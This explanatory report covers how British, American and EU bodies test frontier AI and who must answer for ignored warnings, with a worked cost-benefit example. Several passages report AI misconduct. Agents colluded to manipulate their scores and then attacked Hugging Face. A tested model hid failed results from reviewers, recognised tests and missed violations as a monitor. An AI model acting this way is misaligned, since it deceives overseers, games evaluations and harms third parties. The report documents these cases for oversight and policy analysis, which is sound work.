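# Government Testing of Frontier AI and Answerability for Ignored Warnings

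## Who tests frontier AI for governments and who can act on the results

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and since late 2023 several governments have paid public bodies to test them for abilities that could do serious harm and for safeguards that don't hold. The two best-known evaluation bodies, one British and one American, are not regulators, so they have no legal power to make developers do something or stop doing it. Their role mostly ends once their staff have tested a model and told certain people what they found.

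Most product safety works differently from AI testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, makes the comparison with cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, so the people who see a bad crash test result work for the agency that writes the rules. AI testing began before there were national rules, and outside the European Union such rules mostly don't exist yet.

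### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a planned test of how a model could cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several research questions, including how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks, how well current safeguards prevent misuse, and how reliably systems behave as their makers intend.

To measure a dangerous capability like hacking, testers typically give the model a task with a checkable result, such as breaking into a practice network, along with the tools a human attacker would have. They run the task many times, count the successes, and compare the count with what skilled people or earlier models achieve. The finding is how many tasks the model completed with those tools and that number of attempts. Better tools or more attempts might have produced a higher score, so a high score is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than a low score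 is of its absence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent benchmark that Scale AI made with the American evaluation body to help government agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and may also add filters. In tests of these safeguards, testers try to get the forbidden help anyway. Their findings resemble bug reports, identifying wording or sequences of questions that get past the defences. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of such vulnerabilities in tests before release.

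Unsupervised behaviour is the hardest of these to test. AISI's researchers want to know whether a model can do AI research on its own, copy itself, manipulate people or otherwise evade control. They also want to know whether people could still oversee a somewhat misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its makers intended). Testers usually put the model in a simulated workplace with realistic tools and watch what it does. They then have to interpret what they saw, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave better in it than it would outside.

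Who can act on a finding depends on its type. If testers find a way around a safeguard, the finding should clearly go to the developer, who can fix it. It is less clear who should respond to a high score on a hacking benchmark. The developer could hold the model back, the operators of vulnerable systems could patch them, and a government could respond in several ways or not at all. Other findings concern no single model, including one AISI produced in November 2026.

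### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since set up something similar. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models, and that giving it this power would take legislation.

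The AI Security Institute is well funded for an organisation of its kind. By its own figures, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff besides its policy and operations teams, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in the autumn 2026 Budget, without specifying the period it covers. If all the money arrived in one year, the institute's budget would nearly triple. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year.

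The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites a larger sum, another £500 million from the Budget, but this covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing. The security items in the Treasury's announcement come to £415 million: AISI's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure. AISI, which tests the models, therefore gets less than a third of the itemised money and under a quarter of the £500 million.

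AISI's weak point is that its access to models before release depends on developers choosing to show them, and in September 2026 a foreign government interrupted this access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported from the Telegraph, and access returned after 17 days.

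Neither AISI nor the British government could legally require a test, and without one a minister had no results to act on. Seventeen days is not long, and perhaps no harm came of it.

AISI's staff work with developers to, in the institute's words, "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. The institute's findings also inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments, usually out of public view. The exception came at the end of November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told Burnham that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer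 in recent months. They thought, with a good deal of uncertainty, that if nothing changed AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. They added that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, quoted the conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He had already pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks, and he promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This response to a worrying finding was fast and public, but it was entirely his choice. No statute governs AISI, so none required him to answer its letter by a given date, or at all. A prime minister less interested in the subject could have ignored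 it. He also asked the companies for transparency and cooperation with AISI, but this was a request, not a requirement.

### The American centre

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming probably follows from an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

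ABC News reports that the centre's director, hired in April, lost the job within days, that the replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of the parent institute has also been acting director since then. The same report calls the centre "tiny", mentions departures, and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's extra £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, so the American budget is closer to one-ninth of the British one, and that fraction will fall further as the new British money arrives.

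CAISSI depends on voluntary access too. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new centre and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let the centre access their major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

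CAISI reports its findings to the companies and to its own department. Under a recent informal arrangement, its officials were also asked to report to a White House office. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders have little way to tell what it has found this year or whom it told.

### Executive Order 14409

A separate American process may matter more than CAISI for the most capable hacking models. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 by Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden give the fullest summary in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

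Federal agencies had 60 days to build classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and cyber-intelligence service, decides which models reach that score after consulting White House officials, the civilian cyber defence agency and the Pentagon. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners" chosen with the government, and later more widely.

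The order uses the word "may", so a developer can decline, and it contains no penalty for declining. It also states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Parts of the order do set firm requirements. Levi and colleagues list 30- and 60-day deadlines for federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences, build the benchmarks and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury secretary must form the clearinghouse, which will check reported flaws and prioritise patches. But none of the deadlines in Levi and colleagues' account starts when a model scores badly. After the NSA director applies the label, the next step is up to the developer.

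The administration finalised the framework that carries out this part of the order in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question was already a practical one, given the hold on British testing a few weeks earlier.

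The voluntary scheme has come to look like a licence, partly because of what the administration did over the summer and partly because of the incentives to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations got early access to their strongest cyber models. By mid-July the administration was dictating the choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter, and it had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, likewise described power moving from the companies to the government. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer who stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. A company that wants to sell to the federal government might reasonably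 treat the 30 days as compulsory.

The White House disputes the description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. That seems legally correct, since a permission is a licence only if acting without it is an offence or incurs a penalty. "De facto licensing" is a claim about how companies behave under pressure, and outsiders cannot test it properly while the framework is unpublished. The dispute still matters for who has to answer for a bad decision. Under a real licensing system, an official signs the permission, based on published criteria, and can later be asked to explain it. Here the government may have much of the same influence without any official signing for the decision.

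Secrecy also causes a problem within the testing process. The NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody outside can then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would make the tests more credible, but the agencies would still make the final decision. Liu's main proposals cover who checks the measurements and who gets early access, and they leave open what an official must do when a model does badly in the tests.

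### Who must act

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office can test models and is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The regulator therefore has any findings from the start. The Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the Commission is not required to use its own powers over a dangerous model.

In an imagined example, the water-system case, AISI warns a British minister in March that a new model can break into the control systems of water companies. The minister does nothing. In September somebody uses the model to attack water systems, and towns lose their supply. AISI did its job, but no AI law required anyone to answer its letter to the minister. The developer had shown AISI the model voluntarily and had no British licence to lose. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the Prime Minister's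 Office says will toughen the rules for essential services, including water, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill would give water companies more to do before and after an attack, but it would not require the minister to act on AISI's warning.

Older, more general laws may apply to some of these people. The table covers only arrangements made specifically for frontier AI, and it leaves out American state law.

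| Body | Who tests | Who is told | Who may act | Who must act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | AISI's staff, on models that developers choose to share | The developer; British ministers and officials; allied governments | The developer, by fixing or delaying the model; ministers, by persuasion or by proposing a law | Nobody |
| CAISSI (US) | CAISSI's staff, on models that developers choose to share; separately, federal agencies under Executive Order 14409, with the NSA director deciding which models it covers | The developer; the Commerce Department; informally, an office of the White House. Results under the order are classified | The developer; the White House, by request and through its say over trusted partners | Nobody at federal level |
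| AI Office (EU) | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The European Commission, of which the Office is part | The Commission, by requiring fixes, restricting or withdrawing a model, or imposing fines | Developers of the riskiest models, who must assess and reduce serious risks; the Commission has a choice |

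## What it means to be answerable for a warning

Burnham answered AISI's letter voluntarily. The difference a duty to answer would have made depends on what it means to hold an official to account, and scholars of government disagree about part of that meaning.

### Explanation, judgement and consequences

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

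This is deliberately narrower than everyday use. Bovens excludes propaganda and general information for the public, since neither goes to a forum that can question it. He also excludes an account that the actor was free to give or withhold. But he allows the obligation to be a legal duty, an informal expectation (he mentions press conferences) or something the actor takes on voluntarily, like an audit that nobody demanded. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* similarly allows for moral and practical obligations as well as formal ones, and in an earlier handbook chapter Bovens wrote of an actor who "feels" an obligation to explain. A felt obligation can work well, but it is least reliable when the recipient of a warning would rather not discuss it, which is when a duty would matter most.

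People disagree about whether the definition of answerability should include consequences. In *Conceptualizing Accountability* (1999), the political scientist Andreas Schedler distinguished answerability, which is officials' obligation to tell others what they are doing and explain it, from enforcement, which is the power of others to punish officials who break their public duties. Either can exist without the other. A parliamentary committee may question a minister but have no power to fine or dismiss anyone, while a tax office may fine a company for a late return without asking why.

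Bovens sides with those who want consequences in the definition, because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to punish anybody. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism. He counts the damage that publicity did to her reputation and career, as well as her having to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. The European court eventually did not cut her pension, so the publicity probably harmed her more than the legal proceedings did.

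For warnings, Schedler's two parts are more useful when kept separate, because a government can create one without the other. Here, answerability means the obligation of a named person or office to explain and justify their conduct to someone entitled to ask about it and judge it. A consequence is a court order, damages, a penalty, dismissal or formal public censure that follows an adverse judgement.

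### Responsibility, liability, transparency and regulation

English speakers call people "responsible" when they have a job to do, caused something or deserve blame. None of these involves explaining anything to anyone. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch separates responsibility from explanation more clearly. *Verantwoordelijkheid* is responsibility and *verantwoording* is closer to giving an account, although both words come from the verb for answering. A minister can be responsible for the water supply for years without ever having to explain a decision about it.

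People also use "accountable" as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which good officials have, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call them to account. When Burnham asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible", as the Prime Minister's Office put it, he was asking for the virtue and created no mechanism.

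Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment. A developer could settle a lawsuit after an attack without explaining why it had kept the model on sale, and a minister could give Parliament a full and damning explanation without owing anyone money.

Transparency means people can find out what happened. Bovens regards it as only a precondition for accountability, since nobody in particular has to read the information or ask about it. Anyone can now download the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham. MPs can ask better questions as a result, but its publication doesn't require any minister to act.

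Regulators have power over what others do, but a regulator might order one developer to withdraw a model and answer to nobody for leaving a worse one on sale. If Parliament gave AISI legal powers, that would settle who may act on a finding, but Parliament would still have to decide who must explain a failure to act.

Accountability in Bovens's sense also comes after the fact, when actors explain their conduct. A committee can't sensibly ask a minister why they ignored a warning until the minister has had time to act on it. Bovens adds that accountability also works by anticipation, because officials who expect questions later have a reason to behave differently now. Explaining a decision after an attack doesn't undo the attack, so with warnings about serious harm, most of the benefit has to come from anticipation.

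### Five questions to ask about any warning

Bovens gives a checklist of seven elements for deciding whether a relationship counts as accountability. Adapted to warnings, it becomes five questions:

1. Who receives the warning?
2. What must they do about it?
3. By when?
4. Who judges whether they did it?
5. What follows if they did not?

The answer to the first question has to be a person or an office, because a committee cannot summon "the government" and ask why it never replied.

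A rule might require the recipient of a warning only to consider it and give reasons for their decision, or it might require a specific step, such as suspending sales of a model. Under the weaker rule, a minister may reject the warning. If they read the finding, take advice and explain why the risk is worth bearing, they have not ignored it, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Bovens's checklist has nothing like the deadline. His examples are mostly things that officials did on a particular date, such as spending money or favouring a friend, but a failure to act has no such date. A minister who hasn't answered by June can say that officials are still studying the matter, and can say the same in August, unless a deadline sets the day on which not answering becomes a failure.

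The judge should be someone other than the person who received the warning, and preferably not someone who works for them. A separate body can impose the consequence. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which can expose waste but usually cannot make anyone stop it. Instead, parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

Each answer may come from a law, a convention or the recipient's own choice. A legal duty also binds the next minister, even one with no interest in AI, while a recipient's choice lasts only as long as they want it to.

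### The developer, the evaluation body and the minister

Three parties could have to answer for what happens after a warning, and they would answer for different conduct.

The developer would answer for releasing the model or keeping it on sale. It knows the model best, can usually act fastest and controls much of the evidence. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript of the hearing at which Burnham quoted AISI's letter. In it, the MP Liam Byrne complains that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. If that is right, the company had considerable control over what anyone judging it could see.

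The evaluation body would answer for whether its staff ran a suitable test, were honest about the uncertainty and warned the right person in time, but not for the decision that followed. AISI also could not act as the forum that judges ministers, because it sits inside a government department and so answers to the people it may have to warn.

The minister, or a regulator where there is one, would answer for what they did after the warning arrived.

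The developer, the testers and the minister can each blame the other two. The developer can say the government knew and raised no objection. The testers can say they reported what they found. The minister can say that officials never passed the letter on, or that a company should fix its own product. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is to blame for the result.

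Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time, asking whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act or omission, and whether they acted in ignorance or because they had no choice. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which tends to become a ritual in which the leader accepts full responsibility and nothing happens to them. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which lets off each person in it.

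Once a named minister has received a written warning, ignorance is a poor excuse. Causation is still difficult to establish, because nobody can be certain that the minister would have prevented the attack by acting on the warning.

### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

The letter to Burnham is a real warning to which the five questions apply. Much of its evidence concerned how far AI companies now use AI in their own research. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports two of the figures. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own.)

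A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), lists more of the evidence. At the start of the year, the average OpenAI researcher directed half a day of agent work for each day of their own. That has risen to almost six eight-hour days. The independent evaluator METR estimates that this has made models improve about twice as fast.

Human checking has not kept up. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read around 50 of those. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

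AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results give some reason to doubt that AI can take over the checking. The model suspected a test in 85% of runs, and it hid failed results from reviewers. When checking another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and it missed 51% when the testers also showed it that model's written reasoning.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

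De Zoete and Burnikell were much surer about the present than about the future. They wrote flatly that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. But they prefaced their forecast that AI might outrun human oversight with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They were just as unsure whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

Burnham went a little further than the passages he quoted. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations.

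### What Burnham did, and what obliged him to do it

Burnham received the letter on a Sunday. By Monday afternoon he had read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other House of Commons committees, and published the rest. That evening he followed it with a two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

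Some of this was under way before the letter arrived. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter's date. He also had to respond to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government thinks AI tools made possible. He told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter probably supported an announcement he already wanted to make, so his response is weak evidence of how a prime minister would treat an unwelcome warning.

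| Question | What happened | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the warning? | Burnham, by name | Choice: no law told AISI whom to warn |
| What did he have to do? | Nothing; he published the letter, set up a Cabinet committee and proposed an international agreement | His choice |
| By when? | AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December; the agreement is for 2027 | His choice, and he can change the dates |
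| Who judges? | The Liaison Committee, which questioned him | Convention |
| What follows if he does too little? | Possibly criticism from MPs, the press and voters | Politics |

None of these answers came from a statute. The dates are the weakest of them. The nearest deadline falls on AISI, which gave the warning, not on Burnham, who received it. According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

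The hearing looks more like accountability, since a forum of MPs could ask the prime minister whatever they liked. But Burnham brought the letter himself and picked the passages, and the MPs heard them before they could read the rest. When Byrne followed up, he asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, not whether the principles were an adequate response to the letter. That would have been hard to answer that day anyway, because the warning was one day old and Burnham had plans to describe but almost no conduct to justify. An MP could usefully ask him in a year's time what became of those plans, though nobody has a duty to ask.

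### The facts of the water-system case

Burnham was a willing recipient. The minister in the water-system case is not, and the facts are as follows.

In March an evaluation body writes to a minister about a model that is already on sale. Its testers have found that the model gives unskilled attackers real help in breaking into the control systems of water companies. They put the chance of a grave attack at 2% a year. The developer has the same results. The minister does not reply, ask for advice or record a decision, and the letter stays private. The developer is still selling the model in September, when somebody uses it in an attack.

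If the risk was constant, 2% a year meant about a 1% chance of an attack between March and September. Whether that risk called for action is a separate question, and a reasonable minister might have decided to accept it, but this minister made no decision, so there are no reasons for anyone to examine.

Only the first of the five questions has a firm answer, because the evaluation body addressed its letter to the minister. No AI law set the minister a task or a date, so the minister missed no deadline between March and September. Parliament could have asked about the letter, but MPs didn't know it existed. After the attack, any consequence for the minister would depend heavily on whether the letter became public.

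The other two parties would also have questions to answer. The developer knew as much as the minister did and could have restricted the model without anyone's permission. The evaluation body has the best defence of the three, although someone might fairly ask why it never followed up after writing in March.

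## When a test result is a warning that calls for action

A warning is a finding of possible serious harm that reaches someone able to reduce the risk, in time to do so. The March letter in the water-system case meets that definition. The same finding would not have been a warning if the testers had kept it in their files, sent it only to the schools minister or posted it the day after the attack.

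A letter can also reach the right person in time but fail to warn because the reader can't tell what it means. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) describes warnings of war as mixing claims about knowledge, relevance and action, which are roughly what may happen, why the recipient should care and what the recipient could do. A bare score, such as 14 out of 20 hacking tasks completed, covers a small part of what may happen and neither of the other two. A minister could do more with the letter if the testers explained who could now attack water companies with the model's help, how likely a grave attack was, and how much of the expected damage suspending sales would prevent.

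To get from the score to that letter, testers need a risk model, a step-by-step account of how somebody could turn the AI's ability into harm. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, treats risk models as essential for turning test results into assessments of risk. Much of a risk model concerns things outside the AI, such as who wants to attack water companies and how good the companies' defences are. Some of that information is secret, which gives a government body an advantage over a developer's own testers.

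The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) highlights one recommendation from a book of case studies, that warnings be stated directly and clearly, often in a separate document rather than in a routine report.

### Warnings that nobody hears, believes or acts on

The best-known study of a missed warning is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines how Japan's attack could surprise a country that was reading top-secret Japanese codes. American analysts had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, but they also had intelligence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Wohlstetter called this mass of incomplete and conflicting material "noise", and concluded that analysts couldn't pick the true signals out of it. Anthropic has a similar problem, because its monitors flag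 far more agent transcripts than people read.

A minister who promises to act on "clear evidence" has promised very little without first settling what would count as clear. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting of American military planners who all wanted an unambiguous warning of war. After trying for more than 90 minutes to define one, they disagreed, if anything, more than when they started.

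*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), another chapter of the book by Meyer and colleagues, distinguishes between warnings that officials ignore, disbelieve or don't act on. KCSI's *Born to warn*, an essay by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, gives examples of the first two. Before the 2015 Paris attacks, French agencies cooperated too poorly to combine what they knew, so nobody heard the warning their combined information would have given. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American leaders received intelligence about the virus but mistrusted the services that produced it. In the third kind of failure, officials accept the warning but still do nothing, perhaps because acting would be expensive or politically awkward.

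Who has to answer, and for what, depends on the failure. If the letter never reached the minister, the testers and the minister's officials have to explain why. A minister who read it but didn't believe it should be able to say why they doubted it and why they didn't ask for a second opinion. A minister who believed it has to defend the decision to accept the risk. In the water-system case, nobody can tell which explanation to ask for, because the minister recorded nothing.

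Grønning and Stenslie count a warning as successful even if the decision-maker makes a conscious, informed choice not to act. They also count warnings where the harm happened anyway. American intelligence warned for decades about North Korea's nuclear programme, and successive governments tried inducements and pressure, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. That test alone is not evidence that anyone ignored the warnings.

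Meyer and colleagues tested the common explanation for such disasters, a lack of political will, on the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and found it too simple. Rwanda is their hardest case because so many writers say governments had every warning of the genocide. But according to *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), most of the sources in that literature contained indications, meaning facts from which somebody might have worked out what was coming, rather than actual warnings. Meyer argues in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that better warnings would also make it easier to hold decision-makers to account for rejecting claims from trustworthy sources.

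### False alarms

Some disbelief is reasonable, because even a good test raises many false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models, so 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, are dangerous.

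So roughly five alarms in six are false, even though the test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. That share depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If 1 in 5 models were dangerous, about 69% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Officials should therefore take the same alarm more seriously as AI becomes more capable, and a minister who learned to discount alarms a few years ago may now be discounting them too much.

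A second test helps a lot if it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. A model that fails both is then dangerous about 62% of the time. But requiring two failures also misses more dangerous models, nearly four of the 20 instead of two. If both tests share a flaw, such as an unrealistic practice network, the second helps much less.

The AI Security Institute planned its testing in stages. It would start with quick automated tests, which take a week or two including checks and reporting, and run more thorough ones if the results were worrying. The most thorough tests involve outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, and can take several weeks. The institute acknowledged that a quick test may miss a danger and so prevent the slower test that would have found it.

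False alarms do damage beyond the resources spent responding to them. Before Pearl Harbor, earlier alerts that no attack followed had made America less vigilant. Mistaken warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction contributed to a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Grønning and Stenslie add that a warning that works can look like a false alarm afterwards, because the attack it helped to prevent never happens. If the minister had suspended the model in March and September had passed without an attack, the developer could have complained that the government had cost it £40 million for nothing.

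### When acting is worth the cost

A 16% chance that a model is dangerous may still be plenty to act on. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings although most alarms are false, because leaving costs little and burning is very bad. The general rule is to act when

*probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the loss that acting would avert > cost of acting.*

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a similar rule for negligence, under which a defendant is liable if precautions would have cost less than the probability of injury times the loss (quoted in Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). Hand's rule has no term for the share of harm a precaution averts, so it fits precautions that work completely. Suspending one AI model is unlikely to avert all the harm, since some attackers would switch to another.

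Suppose a grave attack on water systems would do £10 billion of damage, suspending sales would avert half of it, and a year's suspension would cost £40 million. If the testers estimate the probability of such an attack at 2% a year, the expected saving is 0.02 × £10 billion × ½, or £100 million, so the minister should suspend sales. At a probability of 0.5%, the saving falls to £25 million, which is less than the cost, so the minister should not. The break-even probability is 0.8%.

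| Chance of attack in a year | Loss | Share averted | Expected saving | Worth £40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £10 billion | One half | £100 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | £10 billion | One half | £25 million | No |
| 2% | £10 billion | One tenth | £20 million | No |
| 0.5% | £20 billion | One half | £50 million | Yes |

Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 2% with confidence, and two competent advisers could easily differ by that much. The calculation is still useful, because a minister who thinks the two figures equally likely should use their average, 1.25%, which gives a saving of £62.5 million and still favours acting. But with an estimate this uncertain, a minister could reject the warning in good faith, and the reasons would be worth hearing.

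The testers' letter also has to make clear whether the 2% already allows for the possibility that the test is wrong, because careless wording could reverse the minister's decision. The formula works only with a figure that does allow for it. If the 2% applies only when the model is as dangerous as it looks, and there is a 16% chance of that, the overall chance is about 0.3%. The expected saving is then £16 million, and the minister should leave the model on sale.

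Suspending the model late averts less of the damage. If the attackers already have what they need, it may avert only a tenth, and even a 2% risk no longer justifies suspension. A developer that counted only its own losses would reach a different answer from a minister who counted everyone's, because most of the £40 million would fall on the developer and most of the £10 billion on people who have no water.

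Some losses, above all deaths, are irreversible, and money can't make up for them, so a figure of £10 billion may understate them. At a 0.5% chance of the loss, acting becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds £16 billion.

The other effect concerns decisions that can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Suppose a developer is about to make a model downloadable, the estimated risk is 0.5%, and two more weeks of testing would show that the true figure is either 1% or zero, with equal probability. On the present estimate, blocking the release isn't worth the £40 million it would cost. If testing shows a risk of 1%, blocking the release saves £50 million and costs £40 million, a gain of £10 million. If it shows zero, the release goes ahead. Waiting therefore gains £5 million on average, which is more than the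 roughly £1.5 million that the delay costs. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses a related choice, in which an intelligence analyst must either alert a decision-maker at once or wait to learn more while the situation changes.

Governments can do this arithmetic before any test and write the resulting threshold into law, which saves having the argument under pressure.

### How far evaluations can be trusted

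The 90% and 10% error rates are invented. Real ones are very hard to get for AI evaluations, because calculating them would require knowing which models were truly dangerous. In its early years, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too new to certify any system as safe. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and admitted that it was far from able to elicit everything a determined user could get from a model.

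The institute's most relevant method for the water-system case is the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. Testers could use such a study to support a claim that a model gives unskilled attackers real help. But these studies are slow, and AI keeps advancing while they run. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes progress as having outpaced several risk management practices. Risks now emerge while a model is still in development, before the usual tests of a finished product.

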